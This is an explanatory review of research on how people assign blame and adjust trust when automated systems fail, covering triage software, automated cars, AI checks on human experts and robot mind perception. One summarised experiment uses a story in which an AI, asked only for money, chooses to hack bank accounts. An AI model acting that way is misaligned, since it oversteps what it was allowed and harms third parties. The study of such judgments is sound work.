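# Blaming machines when they fail, and what expecting too much of them does to trust

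## What do blame, trust and expectation mean when a machine fails?

When an automated system fails and someone comes to harm, people judge who was at fault and how far to trust the system from then on. Psychologists and lawyers have written mostly about fault, while human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have written mostly about trust. A machine here means any technology that senses, decides or acts in place of a person, from cruise control to chatbots.

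An invented case helps separate the two judgments. An emergency department uses triage software that reads a patient's vital signs and the nurse's notes and recommends whether the patient needs a doctor at once or can wait. A woman having a heart attack arrives with nausea and back pain. The software recommends that she wait, and the nurse accepts the recommendation. Three hours later, the woman has permanent heart damage.

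### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing money

The tool's recommendation helped cause that outcome, and so did the nurse's acceptance of it, the software company's choice of training data and the hospital's decision to buy the product. Blame is a judgment that someone or something is at fault for a bad outcome, beyond having caused it, so identifying these causes doesn't settle who was at fault.

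In practice, people distinguish between causing harm and being to blame for it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts, and asked them to rate the AI and its user separately, from 0 to 100, on causality and on blame. In one version, the user chose both the goal and the method, and the AI only carried out instructions. Participants still saw the AI as a substantial cause, rating it 62 for causality, but gave it 47 for blame. They gave the user 82 for causality and 87 for blame.

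Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and only a person or an organisation can bear it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that under current American law, an AI system cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone. Any money for the woman with the damaged heart has to come from the nurse, the hospital, the company or an insurer.

Legal liability doesn't always follow blame. Fault-based liability requires intentional or negligent conduct, which can be hard to prove. According to *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare*, the patient may be unable to show that a flawed algorithm caused the harm, or that anyone could have foreseen the flaw. A hospital that everybody blames may therefore owe nothing. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for a defective product without any proof of negligence, so it may owe a great deal even if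 nobody thinks it behaved badly. Who pays for the same harm also depends on the liability model. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* describes one model that partly shields clinicians who reasonably rely on a certified system, another that leaves them fully liable because it treats the AI as only a tool, and a third that pays patients from insurance or a collective fund.

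The word "responsibility" needs care because researchers have used it to mean causing, intending, having a duty, or simply blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares several classic theories, places it between cause and blame. In its account, someone can cause an outcome without being responsible for it, and can be responsible without being to blame.

### How people arrive at blame

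That confusion is why Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, left responsibility out of their theory altogether. Their path model of blame breaks the judgment into simpler parts, which people usually consider in this order:

1. Someone notices an event that violates a norm. Patients with heart attacks should not sit in a waiting room for three hours.
2. They look for an agent, a person or group, who caused it. If they find none, they may feel angry or sad, but blame has no target.
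3. They judge whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, they turn to the agent's reasons. A good reason, such as self-defence, lowers blame and a selfish one raises it.
4. If the agent did not intend the event, they consider whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and whether the agent could have (capacity). Capacity covers both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it.

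Most machine failures are unintentional, so blame for them depends almost entirely on obligation and capacity. The triage nurse plainly had an obligation, which came with her job. Her capacity is less clear, because it depends on whether she had time to examine the patient herself and the authority to overrule the software. The company had an obligation too, and its capacity depends on what it knew. If its own tests had shown that the tool missed heart attacks in women without chest pain, it could have foreseen this failure.

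In their model, Malle and his co-authors reserve blame for agents who can understand norms, remember them and adjust their behaviour accordingly, which is why people excuse infants. Triage software seems to fail that test, but some people still blame machines.

Malle and colleagues report evidence for the model from experiments in their own laboratory. Participants read about a bad event and could ask for more information before deciding who was to blame. As the model predicts, they mostly asked about causes first, then intention, then reasons. The pattern held when they had two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information. There is less evidence on obligation, since most experimenters use stories in which it is obvious.

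Nguyen and colleagues have since tested the model on harms involving generative AI. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and asked them yes-or-no questions about whether the victim, the user and the deployer (the organisation that puts an AI system into service) had each caused the harm, been obliged to prevent it and been able to prevent it. The model ranked the parties well. Among those who had caused harm unintentionally, the party with more of these factors received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. The model predicted the size of each share poorly, since parties with identical answers received shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance.

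Expectations also affect how much capacity people think a machine has. Suppose the hospital advertises that its triage tool spots heart attacks better than senior doctors do, and the woman's brother believes it. He will think the tool could easily have caught this case, and under the path model, a greater capacity to prevent harm means more blame when the harm occurs. Three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* support part of this reasoning. Participants rated people with relevant knowledge as more causal than ignorant people who had done the same thing, because it was easier to imagine how the knowledgeable people could have prevented the outcome. But the experiments measured judgments of causation rather than blame, and extending the results from knowledgeable people to capable machines is an inference. It is also unclear whom or what the brother would blame more. He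 might blame the tool or the company that built it, and he might excuse the nurse, since few people would double-check something that outperforms senior doctors.

### Will it happen again?

Blame concerns what an agent should have done, but expectations about the future depend more on what kind of cause was at work. The psychologist Bernard Weiner gave the standard account of these causes in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (1985). He argued that people sort the causes of success and failure along three dimensions: locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), stability (whether it lasts) and controllability (whether someone could have changed it by choice). When a pupil fails mathematics, lack of aptitude is an internal, stable and uncontrollable cause, while having done no work this term is an internal, controllable and perhaps temporary one.

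People tend to feel anger when somebody could have controlled the cause of a harm, and pity when the person who suffers or fails could not have controlled it. Weiner did not think these links always hold, but the evidence for them is good. Reisenzein (2014) notes that 39 studies with nearly 8,000 participants had tested a model in which controllability affects anger or pity, which in turn affects willingness to help, and that most of the studies supported it.

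People are more certain that an outcome will happen again when they attribute it to a stable cause, and may not expect a repeat when the cause seems temporary. This applies to products as well as pupils. Weiner cites work by Valerie Folkes in which consumers who attributed a faulty product to a bad company expected more trouble and wanted their money back, while those who attributed it to a bad shipment were content with a replacement.

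Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, applied the idea to forecasting software. After the system made a mistake, participants who thought a similar error was likely to recur were less satisfied with it. How much control they thought the system had over the error made no direct difference to their satisfaction. The study measured trust separately and did not ask about blame.

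In the hospital example, suppose investigators find that the tool has always been weak on heart attacks without chest pain. That cause is stable, so staff have good reason to trust the tool less with the next such patient. Now suppose the tool never received the woman's blood pressure because a technician had unplugged a monitor to charge a phone. People may be furious with the technician, because the cause was entirely controllable, but they have little reason to trust the tool less tomorrow. Blame can therefore be high while trust barely changes. Trust can also fall with little blame, if the weakness is permanent but nobody could have known about it.

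### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most influential definition of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to technology. The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as switching the system on or following its advice. Trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a system but not use it because setting it up takes too long, or distrust it but use it anyway because there is no alternative.

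More trust is therefore not always better. What Lee and See wanted was calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can actually do. When trust runs above capability, people overuse the machine. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. When trust falls short of capability, people underuse the machine, as some paper mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. (The technical terms are misuse and disuse.)

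Trust that is well calibrated overall can still be wrong in its details. A person's trust has good resolution when it rises and falls with the machine's capability. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives an example of poor resolution, in which someone trusts a robot equally whether it grasps objects successfully 60% or 90% of the time. Trust has specificity when it fits the particular function and moment. A nurse with specific trust might rely on the triage tool for broken bones, check it carefully for back pain, and ignore it while a monitor is unplugged.

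*From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, describes measuring appropriate reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Improving one rate can worsen the other. Say the triage tool is right about 950 of every 1,000 patients. A nurse who always follows it accepts every correct recommendation and catches none of the 50 errors. Her colleague overrides it 100 times, catching 40 errors but rejecting 60 correct recommendations, and so ends up with 70 mistakes instead of 50. The colleague may still be the better nurse, because missing a heart attack can kill a patient, while sending a healthy patient to the doctor too early wastes only some minutes.

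A single failure is weak evidence about whether a tool deserves trust. A nurse who already knew that the tool was wrong about one patient in twenty learns little from one more mistake, unless it reveals a pattern.

### The expectation gap

Many people do not know the error rate. The expectation gap is the difference between how well a person expects a system to perform and how well it actually performs. If the brother thought the tool was right 999 times in 1,000, his gap is 49 patients per thousand. He has never used the tool, so he has no reliance to calibrate, but he can still have a gap, as can a juror or a newspaper reader.

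Expectation-confirmation theory is an old idea in consumer research. As *From Rights to Rites* (2026) summarises it, users compare what they get with what they expected. The paper adds that designers help to create those expectations through a product's tone, its default settings and what it discloses. Candrian and Scherer define a failure as performance below what the user expected, so the same output can be a failure for one person and not for another.

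In practice, people tend to expect more from machines than they deliver. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that users, vendors and developers consistently overestimated the benefits before deployment in software engineering, clinical documentation and clinical decision support. Some people may go further and assume that machines are almost never wrong, a belief known as the perfect automation schema. A wider gap between expectation and performance may produce a harsher reaction, including algorithm aversion, the preference for a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well, but this needs to be tested separately for blame and for trust.

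### Measuring the reaction

Researchers have three usual ways of running such tests, and the results are not interchangeable.

The simplest method is a blame rating, in which participants score each party on its own scale. Carro and Lagnado used this method, and in the version of their story where the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack bank accounts, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. Because the scales are separate, the ratings need not add up to 100 (here they total 123), and participants can judge that everyone behaved badly or that nobody did.

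Nguyen and colleagues asked for shares of blame as percentages because courts need percentages to divide compensation. The shares have to add up to 100, so one party's share can fall simply because another party is added. If the hospital's inquiry adds the software company to a form that previously named only the nurse and the hospital, the nurse's share will probably drop, even if nobody thinks any better of her. Shares also don't measure how strongly people blame anyone, since a furious juror and an indifferent one can both write 50/50.

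The third method measures trust or reliance before and after an error. Candrian and Scherer had participants forecast students' grades over 12 rounds with advice from a system that was nearly perfect except in round six, when it was off by more than 20%. After every round, participants rated their confidence in the system from 0% to 100%. After the error, confidence averaged 67% among those told the system was "AI" and 57% among those told it was "algorithmic", although both groups had seen identical forecasts. These scores alone don't show which group lost more trust, because one may have started higher. In a second experiment, on stock and cryptocurrency prices, they adjusted for trust in the round before the error, and a difference between the labels remained.

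Even a careful before-and-after study depends on what it measures. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) observes that much research still asks for a single overall trust score, which cannot show whether trust matches the machine's capability. Other studies count how often users follow the machine's advice. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers have used this count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, which are different things. Raees and Papangelis's review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), concludes that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system when they should. The morning after the heart attack, the nurse may tell a researcher that her trust in the tool has halved and still accept every recommendation, because the waiting room is full and she has no time to do otherwise.

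## Who gets blamed when a person and a machine share the work?

Most experiments on this question describe a car crash, and their results seem to contradict one another. Participants blame the human driver more in some experiments, the machine more in others, and both equally in a few.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Some describe a single accident in which a person and a machine both took part, and ask how much blame each deserves. Others show different groups accidents that differ only in who was in control, and compare the groups' ratings.

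The triage case shows why the answers can differ. If people are told that the software and the nurse both missed the heart attack, they might put most of the blame on the nurse because she had the last word. Suppose instead that one hospital lets the software decide alone, another has only a nurse, and each sends a woman with the same symptoms to the waiting room. The same people might be angrier with the software than with the nurse. These judgments are consistent because people are dividing blame for a shared mistake only in the first case.

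### When both drivers make a mistake

The best-known experiments on blame for a crash when a human and a machine share the driving come from Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Between 2016 and 2019 they ran five studies in which Americans read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In most versions, a primary driver steered while a secondary driver watched and could override, and either could be a human or a machine. A machine that steers while a human watches resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and the reverse arrangement resembles Toyota's Guardian system.

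The pedestrian died in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver headed straight for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing.

After a bad intervention, only one driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more. In the first study (786 participants), the driver who erred scored 64 points higher on a 100-point scale than the driver who didn't. Whether that driver was human or machine made no reliable difference. After a missed intervention, both drivers had made a mistake, and humans scored about 17 points higher than machines.

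This gap seems to come from leniency towards machines that have a human partner. When both drivers were machines, the machines scored 68. A primary machine with a human backup scored 57, and a backup machine with a human at the wheel scored 53, although the machines behaved identically in every case. The second study found the same pattern when the baseline was a machine driving alone, which scored 76, against 60 and 49 for machines that shared the car with a human. Participants rated each driver on a separate scale, so adding a human did not force the machine's score down. They also gave humans and machines similar ratings for competence, so they did not seem to think less of the machine's skill.

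Two features of the data make the result less striking. The first three studies combined ratings of blame with ratings of who caused the death, which people can judge separately. The last two studies asked only about blame and presented the crash as a realistic news article. Participants blamed the human more by 11 points in an online sample of 375, but by only 2.6 points in a sample of 2,000 that the polling company YouGov matched to the American population. Although 33 of 40 demographic groups blamed the human more, a difference of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale is very small.

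Awad and colleagues warned, based on this result, that the public may under-react to faults in automated cars, that juries may let manufacturers off, and that national safety rules may have to make up for this. They pointed to the first fatal Tesla Autopilot crash, in 2016, after which a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators later found no evidence for the rumour. The worry is reasonable, but the large sample gives it limited support. When the machine was the primary driver, those participants still blamed it substantially, giving it about 66 points out of 100. In the Benavides case, a Florida jury has since put part of the fault for a fatal crash on Tesla.

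### When the driver had little chance to react

In these stories, the human fails to act. Real drivers who supervise a machine often have a better excuse, because people are bad at watching a system that almost always works. Their attention drifts, they lose track of what is happening on the road, and they may not have enough time to respond when the car suddenly hands back control. Even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods.

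Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether the public makes allowances for this. They gave 250 licensed drivers one of five stories each. In every story, the car drives itself well for a long time, then reaches a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over at once. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying full attention, looking for a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news on the car's screen, or daydreaming about a holiday.

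Participants rated the distracted drivers as less aware of the situation and less able to prevent the crash than the attentive driver, yet held them more responsible. Lower ratings for ability did not reduce the ratings for responsibility. Participants judged drivers whose minds had wandered no less harshly than drivers who were searching for podcasts. In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility ratings were about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer, and neither rating rose when the driver was less able to act.

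Despite the paper's title, Beckers and colleagues asked participants how far each party was "responsible for the accident". They kept the wording broad on purpose, to include legal, causal and moral responsibility as well as the duties of a role. Some participants may therefore have been reporting whose job it was to prevent the crash, rather than how much blame anyone deserved.

Their written explanations support this. Many wrote that the driver had chosen to use such a car, or should have known from the manual that it needed supervision. In terms of the path model of blame, they gave great weight to the driver's obligation and almost none to the driver's capacity. Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, but the participants' view is partly defensible. A driver who can't react because he is reading the news is at fault for reading it, just as a drunk driver can't use slow reflexes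 as an excuse. This argument is weaker for a driver whose mind wanders involuntarily, and it fails for the attentive driver, whom participants also held mainly responsible. The attentive driver is close to what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

The participants had read nothing about how supervising a machine reduces attention, and 201 of the 250 rarely or never drove partially automated cars. People with more experience of this problem might judge the driver differently.

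### The same mistake in separate crashes

When the human and the machine are in different cars, the pattern often reverses. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) had each participant read several crash stories, either all about human drivers or all about automated cars. The first study had 198 participants and used simple and complex traffic situations. The second had 317 and added novel situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get around a stationary vehicle.

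In both studies, participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers overall. In the second study, they did so in complex and novel situations, but the result for simple ones was inconclusive. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may look small. The situation affected blame much more than the kind of driver did. Averaged across both kinds of driver in the second study, blame for mistakes was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

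The participants did not go easier on machines in novel situations, where computers tend to struggle, or harder on them in complex ones, where computers can react faster than people, though the researchers had thought they might.

Expecting machines to drive perfectly was not the reason participants blamed them, either. When asked after the stories whether they had thought a mistake was going to happen, participants gave an average answer of 5.35 for machines and 5.02 for humans, so machines' errors surprised them slightly less. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard than they expect them to meet, just as a teacher can demand punctuality from a pupil who is always late. The evidence is weak, because the researchers improvised the question and asked it only after participants had read about one crash after another. But it does separate what people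 predict a machine will do from what they think it ought to do, which are easily confused because both are called "expectations".

Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues also found harsher reactions to machines when a human and an automated system share the driving of a car. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, participants read about a hypothetical crash caused by either the automation or the human driver. They assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer when the automation caused the crash than they assigned when the human did. They also thought the victim of an automation-caused crash should receive more compensation, and they judged that crash more severe and less acceptable, whether the victim was injured or killed.

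Liu's team compared reactions to two different crashes, each caused by only one party. The title of that announcement is easy to misread as a claim that people blame the system more than the driver for the same crash, which would contradict Awad and colleagues.

Liu and his colleagues call the difference "blame attribution asymmetry" and think emotion may explain it. Crashes caused by automation provoke more negative feelings, and anger can make people more willing to assign blame. But in *Blame games*, an experiment with 250 participants, errors by humans provoked stronger negative emotions than errors by AI, whether the error was minor or serious. The experiment measured emotion, not blame, so it doesn't refute Liu's result, but it casts doubt on the idea that people are generally angrier with machines.

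The largest of these comparisons suggests that the difference also depends on how much people know about the crash. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people to act as investigators of a collision at a busy junction. One of the cars was either a taxi with a human driver or a self-driving car. The first description was deliberately vague, and at that stage participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the human driver (64 points to 60). They then learned whether the driver or car had wanted the crash, had caused it intentionally, could have foreseen or prevented it, and had tried to prevent it. After learning this, they gave more blame overall, and the difference between human and machine disappeared.

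People may therefore fall back on a mild suspicion of machines when they know little about a case, such as when they read in a newspaper only that a driverless car hit someone. A juror who has heard two weeks of testimony has much more information to use. However, some of the details given to participants were strange, and it is hard to know how they interpreted a self-driving car that "desired" a crash. Participants also blamed drivers and cars that had been unable to prevent the crash about five points more than those that had been able to, which went against the path model.

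Earlier comparisons are just as mixed. Stojilović and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed self-driving cars less than human drivers, and another in which people blamed the cars more, especially when the outcome was serious. They also cite Zhang, Wallbridge, Jones and Morgan (2021), whose participants blamed the automated car more in five scenarios out of six. Participants blamed the human driver more in the sixth, where a car overtook a stopped bus and hit people crossing in front of the bus. The researchers reasoned that only a human would have guessed that a stopped bus means pedestrians nearby.

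### The organisation behind the driver

A machine driver also changes how much people blame the others involved. Stojilović and colleagues found that the taxi company received 68 points of blame when its car drove itself and 35 when it employed a human driver, whereas blame for the human and machine drivers differed by four points at most. The injured victim also received slightly more blame after colliding with a self-driving car, 26 points compared with 21.

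One plausible explanation is that, without a human driver, people who want to blame a person or an organisation can only blame the company that put the car on the road. They seem to blame the company in addition to the car, which they blamed about as much as they blamed the human driver.

The opposite may be true for public authorities. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information* describes a survey experiment in which 1,098 Chinese citizens judged administrative errors. They blamed the government less when an AI system had made the decision or helped with it. Perhaps an official decision belongs to the authority whoever makes it, so involving an AI system lets people shift part of the blame. The contrast could also come from differences between countries, or between a car crash and an administrative error.

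### How much the designs explain

In most of these experiments, the machine is a partner or a substitute for a human driver. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, looked at cases where a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm. Their three studies, with 628 participants in total, covered driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever party had violated a norm, and the effect was the same size for humans and machines. In the third study, more blame for one party went with less blame for the other, regardless of which was the machine.

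The table sets the results on human and machine drivers, or other agents, side by side.

| Study | What participants judged | Who made a mistake | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Human and machine in one crash | Both | Human higher by 3 to 17 points | Blame, pooled with causation in three of five studies |
| Awad and colleagues | Human and machine in one crash | Secondary driver only | No reliable difference | Blame pooled with causation |
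| Beckers and colleagues | Driver, car and maker in one crash | Driver fails to take over from the car | Driver much higher | Responsibility |
| Franklin and colleagues | Separate crashes | The only driver | Machine higher | Blame |
| Liu and colleagues | Separate crashes of shared cars | Human or automation | Automation higher | Blame and responsibility |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Separate crashes | Unclear at first, then detailed | Machine 4 points higher, then no difference | Blame |
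| Meier and colleagues | Independent human and machine | Party that violates a norm | No difference | Blame |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers comes from the difference between dividing blame within a crash and comparing blame across crashes. Awad and colleagues found high blame scores for a machine that drove alone and lower scores for one that shared its mistake with a human. Franklin and colleagues studied only lone drivers, so they could not have observed the leniency that comes from having a human partner. The two papers, which share an author, Edmond Awad, can both be right.

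People's assumptions about humans and machines can also have more influence on blame when both parties made a mistake, because people then have to weigh one failure against the other. If only one party did something wrong, it is obvious whom to blame, and it makes little difference whether that party is a machine.

In Awad's studies, people put relatively little blame on the machine both when a human supervised it and when it was supposed to catch the human's mistakes. In the first study, its blame score was 57 when the human supervised and 53 when the machine did. A human supervisor's duty to catch the machine's mistakes therefore explains less of this pattern than one might expect. The presence of a human in the car seems to matter more than whether the human is in charge.

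The two teams' results still conflict in one case. When a secondary driver swerved into a pedestrian, Awad and colleagues could compare a machine's mistake in one car with a human's mistake in another, much as Liu's team did. Liu's team found that people judged the machine more harshly, but Awad's team found no reliable difference. The design of the comparison can't explain this, so the cause may be the wording of the stories or the participants.

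The results from Meier and colleagues also don't establish that people hold independent machines to exactly the same standard as humans. The gap in Awad's national sample was 2.6 points, and it took 2,000 people to measure. Three studies with 628 participants in total could easily miss a difference that small.

A machine may not need to be independent for people to treat it as partly responsible for harm. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports an experiment on drivers who used either an AI assistant or an ordinary navigation instrument. Participants held the AI assistant, but not the ordinary instrument, partly responsible for good and bad outcomes, even while insisting that the AI was just a tool.

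### Stories are not crashes

All this evidence on blame comes from people reading or hearing about invented events, a problem Awad and colleagues discuss. Research shows large gaps between what people say in hypothetical moral dilemmas and what they do in real ones, but these gaps mostly concern people's own behaviour. Participants in blame studies judge strangers, as newspaper readers and jurors do, so their answers may carry over better to real events.

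Real crashes still differ from the stories used in experiments. A story can state that the machine failed to swerve, but after a real crash the manufacturer, the driver and the victim's family often disagree about whether the machine failed, and the manufacturer may hold most of the data. People also see photographs of real accidents and hear from grieving relatives and commentators. Franklin and colleagues expect news coverage and social pressure to enlarge the small differences they found, because people tend to adopt the majority view around them. This is a guess that their experiments did not test. Awad's team describes coverage of the early Tesla and Uber crashes as concentrating on the human drivers, which would push opinion the other way.

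The choice of participants also limits these findings. Most came from online platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and they were fairly young, with a median age of 25 in Beckers's study and about 33 in Awad's first three studies. Awad's team collected its last data in March 2019, when very few people had ever ridden in a driverless car. People who ride in one regularly may have quite different ideas about what counts as an ordinary mistake.

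Blaming someone in a questionnaire also has no consequences for anyone. A juror who assigns 30% of the fault to a carmaker knows that the company will have to pay damages, and a passenger who blames her own car may have to stop using it. None of these studies shows how people would respond if their answers had consequences.

### When an AI corrects an expert

In another common division of labour, a human expert deals with patients, students or clients, and an AI system checks the expert's work. Two experiments published in 2026 looked at what happens to trust when the expert makes a mistake and the AI catches it.

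In the first study, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some sessions, everything went smoothly. In other sessions, the adviser missed that one of the chosen courses was invalid. Depending on the session, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, found it by using an AI assistant, or got an alert from an AI assistant that monitored the session automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

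The mistake still damaged trust in the adviser. When the adviser worked without AI, participants' trust averaged 85 out of 100 if there was no mistake and 64 if there was one. When the adviser used the AI, the averages were 83 and 67. Willingness to use the adviser again also fell, from 6.4 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale in the group without AI. The AI assistant caught the mistake, but trust in it hardly changed, with no detectable increase.

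Trust seemed to drop somewhat less when an AI was involved, especially one that monitored automatically, but the differences were not statistically reliable. The study had 157 people spread over six conditions, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

In a second experiment with higher stakes, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg and asked them to imagine being the patient. In the versions with errors, the technician twice lost sight of the vein or produced a poor image, then corrected the problem with the help of a reference book or an AI. When the researchers combined these results with those from the advising study, errors again lowered trust in the human expert and had no detectable effect on trust in the AI. They did not directly test whether errors lowered trust in the human more than in the AI, so the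 contrast is only suggestive.

How the AI became involved made a difference in medicine, though it hadn't in advising. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician asked the AI for help, and 4.6 when there was no AI. Automatic monitoring apparently made the technician look more competent, though the technician had done nothing to earn it.

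Both experiments measured trust but not blame. Kim and colleagues suggest that people still see the human adviser as responsible, but acknowledge inferring this from the trust ratings. The inference is shaky because a student can decide that an adviser is careless with rules, and go to someone else next term, without thinking the adviser deserves blame.

The AI in these experiments was also never wrong, so participants had no reason to trust it less. They did not trust it more either, which is the more interesting finding, although one or two successful corrections are not much evidence of reliability. The results do not show what would happen if the AI rejected a good scan and the technician repeated it against her own judgment.

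## Why do some people blame the machine itself?

Participants in the crash experiments put a good deal of blame on the cars, although nobody can fine a car or make it feel ashamed. The usual explanation in psychology is that people blame whatever seems to have a mind. People don't blame a falling rock for killing a hiker, because they don't think the rock could have chosen to fall somewhere else.

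### Planning and feeling

Mind perception means attributing mental abilities to something, whether or not it has them. Psychologists divide these abilities into agency and experience. Agency covers planning, self-control, awareness of one's surroundings and acting by choice. Experience covers feelings, such as pain and pleasure. People readily credit robots with some agency. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) cites a survey of 2,399 people, who thought a social robot had more capacity for things like planning and self-control than a dog or a baby. People are more likely to see a mind in a robot if it looks human, acts without human input and appears aware of its situation, according to Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*.

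Agency would attract blame because something that can foresee consequences and choose between actions could have acted differently, which is called capacity in the path model of blame. The role of experience is less clear. People may see little point in blaming something that can't suffer or feel remorse. They may also think that a machine without feelings can't understand what it means to hurt someone.

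### What a label changes

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested whether a label alone makes people see agency in a machine. In their first experiment, 145 people each read eight short accounts of accidents in settings such as factories and hospitals. In one, a metal rod moving along a production line impaled a worker in the shoulder. Half of the accounts involved an "autonomous robot" and half a "machine", but the scenarios were otherwise the same. On seven-point scales, participants rated the robots 0.27 points higher than the machines on agency and 0.29 points higher on blame. They blamed the manager in charge of safety about equally in both cases.

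In a second experiment, with 143 people, the differences were similar, at 0.30 and 0.35 points. Participants also rated experience, scoring it close to zero for both robots and machines. Perceived agency statistically accounted for about half of the label's effect on blame in each experiment. That doesn't prove that perceiving agency causes blame, since someone who has decided to blame a robot might then rate it as better able to control itself.

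The third experiment changed the robot's abilities directly. The 282 participants read about a military robot that had either advanced or basic sensors, navigation and independence from human oversight. During a raid, the robot fired its machine gun, and a girl later died of her wounds. Participants rated the advanced robot's blame at 3.5 out of 7 and the basic one's at 3.0. They rated the commanding officer's blame at 5.0 in both cases, and the robot operator's slightly lower.

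These effects are small, and the first two experiments averaged ratings of blame with ratings of whether the robot had caused the accident. The third didn't, so it is better evidence about blame.

Changing the human's job may have a larger effect. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes an experiment with 164 people. Participants usually blamed the human for a workplace accident if the human was operating the robot. They usually blamed the robot if it was autonomous and the human only monitored it, according to NC State, the lead psychologist's university. Dawtry and Callan's participants, by contrast, always blamed the humans more. But in their first story, Dawtry and Callan more or less told participants whom to blame by calling the manager "directly responsible" for safety.

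Kim and Hinds (2006) found in *Who Should I Blame?* that when a robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of both the credit and the blame, and gave less to themselves and other participants. Unlike readers of an accident story, these people had their own performance to defend, which may be why they blamed the humans less.

Kim and Hinds also varied transparency, meaning whether the robot explained its behaviour. Explanations reduced people's blame for the other participants but not for the robot. The effect was stronger when the robot was more autonomous. Perhaps the explanation showed that the trouble had started with the robot rather than with someone mishandling it.

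### How much a machine has to understand

A robot can act alone without understanding what it is doing. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart examined how sophisticated a machine must be before people blame it. Their 347 participants read about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser despite a 20% risk that it will pollute the groundwater.

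There were three versions of Jarvis. The basic one had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". The middle one had all of these concepts, could hold a conversation, and formed and tested hypotheses about what people were thinking, an ability known as theory of mind. The most advanced one also had something like emotions, which it learned through associations such as linking "distress" with a low battery.

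Participants blamed the basic robot much less than the other two, and thought it much less aware that it was putting people's health at risk. The simulated emotions made no further difference. Yet participants thought using the fertiliser was about equally wrong in all three cases. Apparently they could see an action as wrong without thinking the robot understood enough to deserve blame for it.

The middle robot in Kneer and Stuart's experiment gained theory of mind, language and the concept of human health all at once, so the experiment can't show that theory of mind is the threshold, as they conclude. The concept of health alone might be enough, since a robot without it can't know that it is endangering anyone's health. Many people now use chatbots that hold conversations and infer what the user wants, so they may judge such a robot differently from participants in 2021.

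The company received somewhat less blame when it used a more sophisticated robot, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. This is only weak evidence that sophisticated robots shift blame away from their owners.

In contrast, the first of three studies in Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that an AI's perceived capacity to feel predicted its share of responsibility more strongly than its perceived agency did. The 180 participants read about moral violations based on real events, such as photo software that labelled African Americans as gorillas. They divided responsibility, as percentages, among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Participants who rated the AI's mind one point higher on a seven-point scale gave the AI, on average, about four percentage points more responsibility and the company about three fewer.

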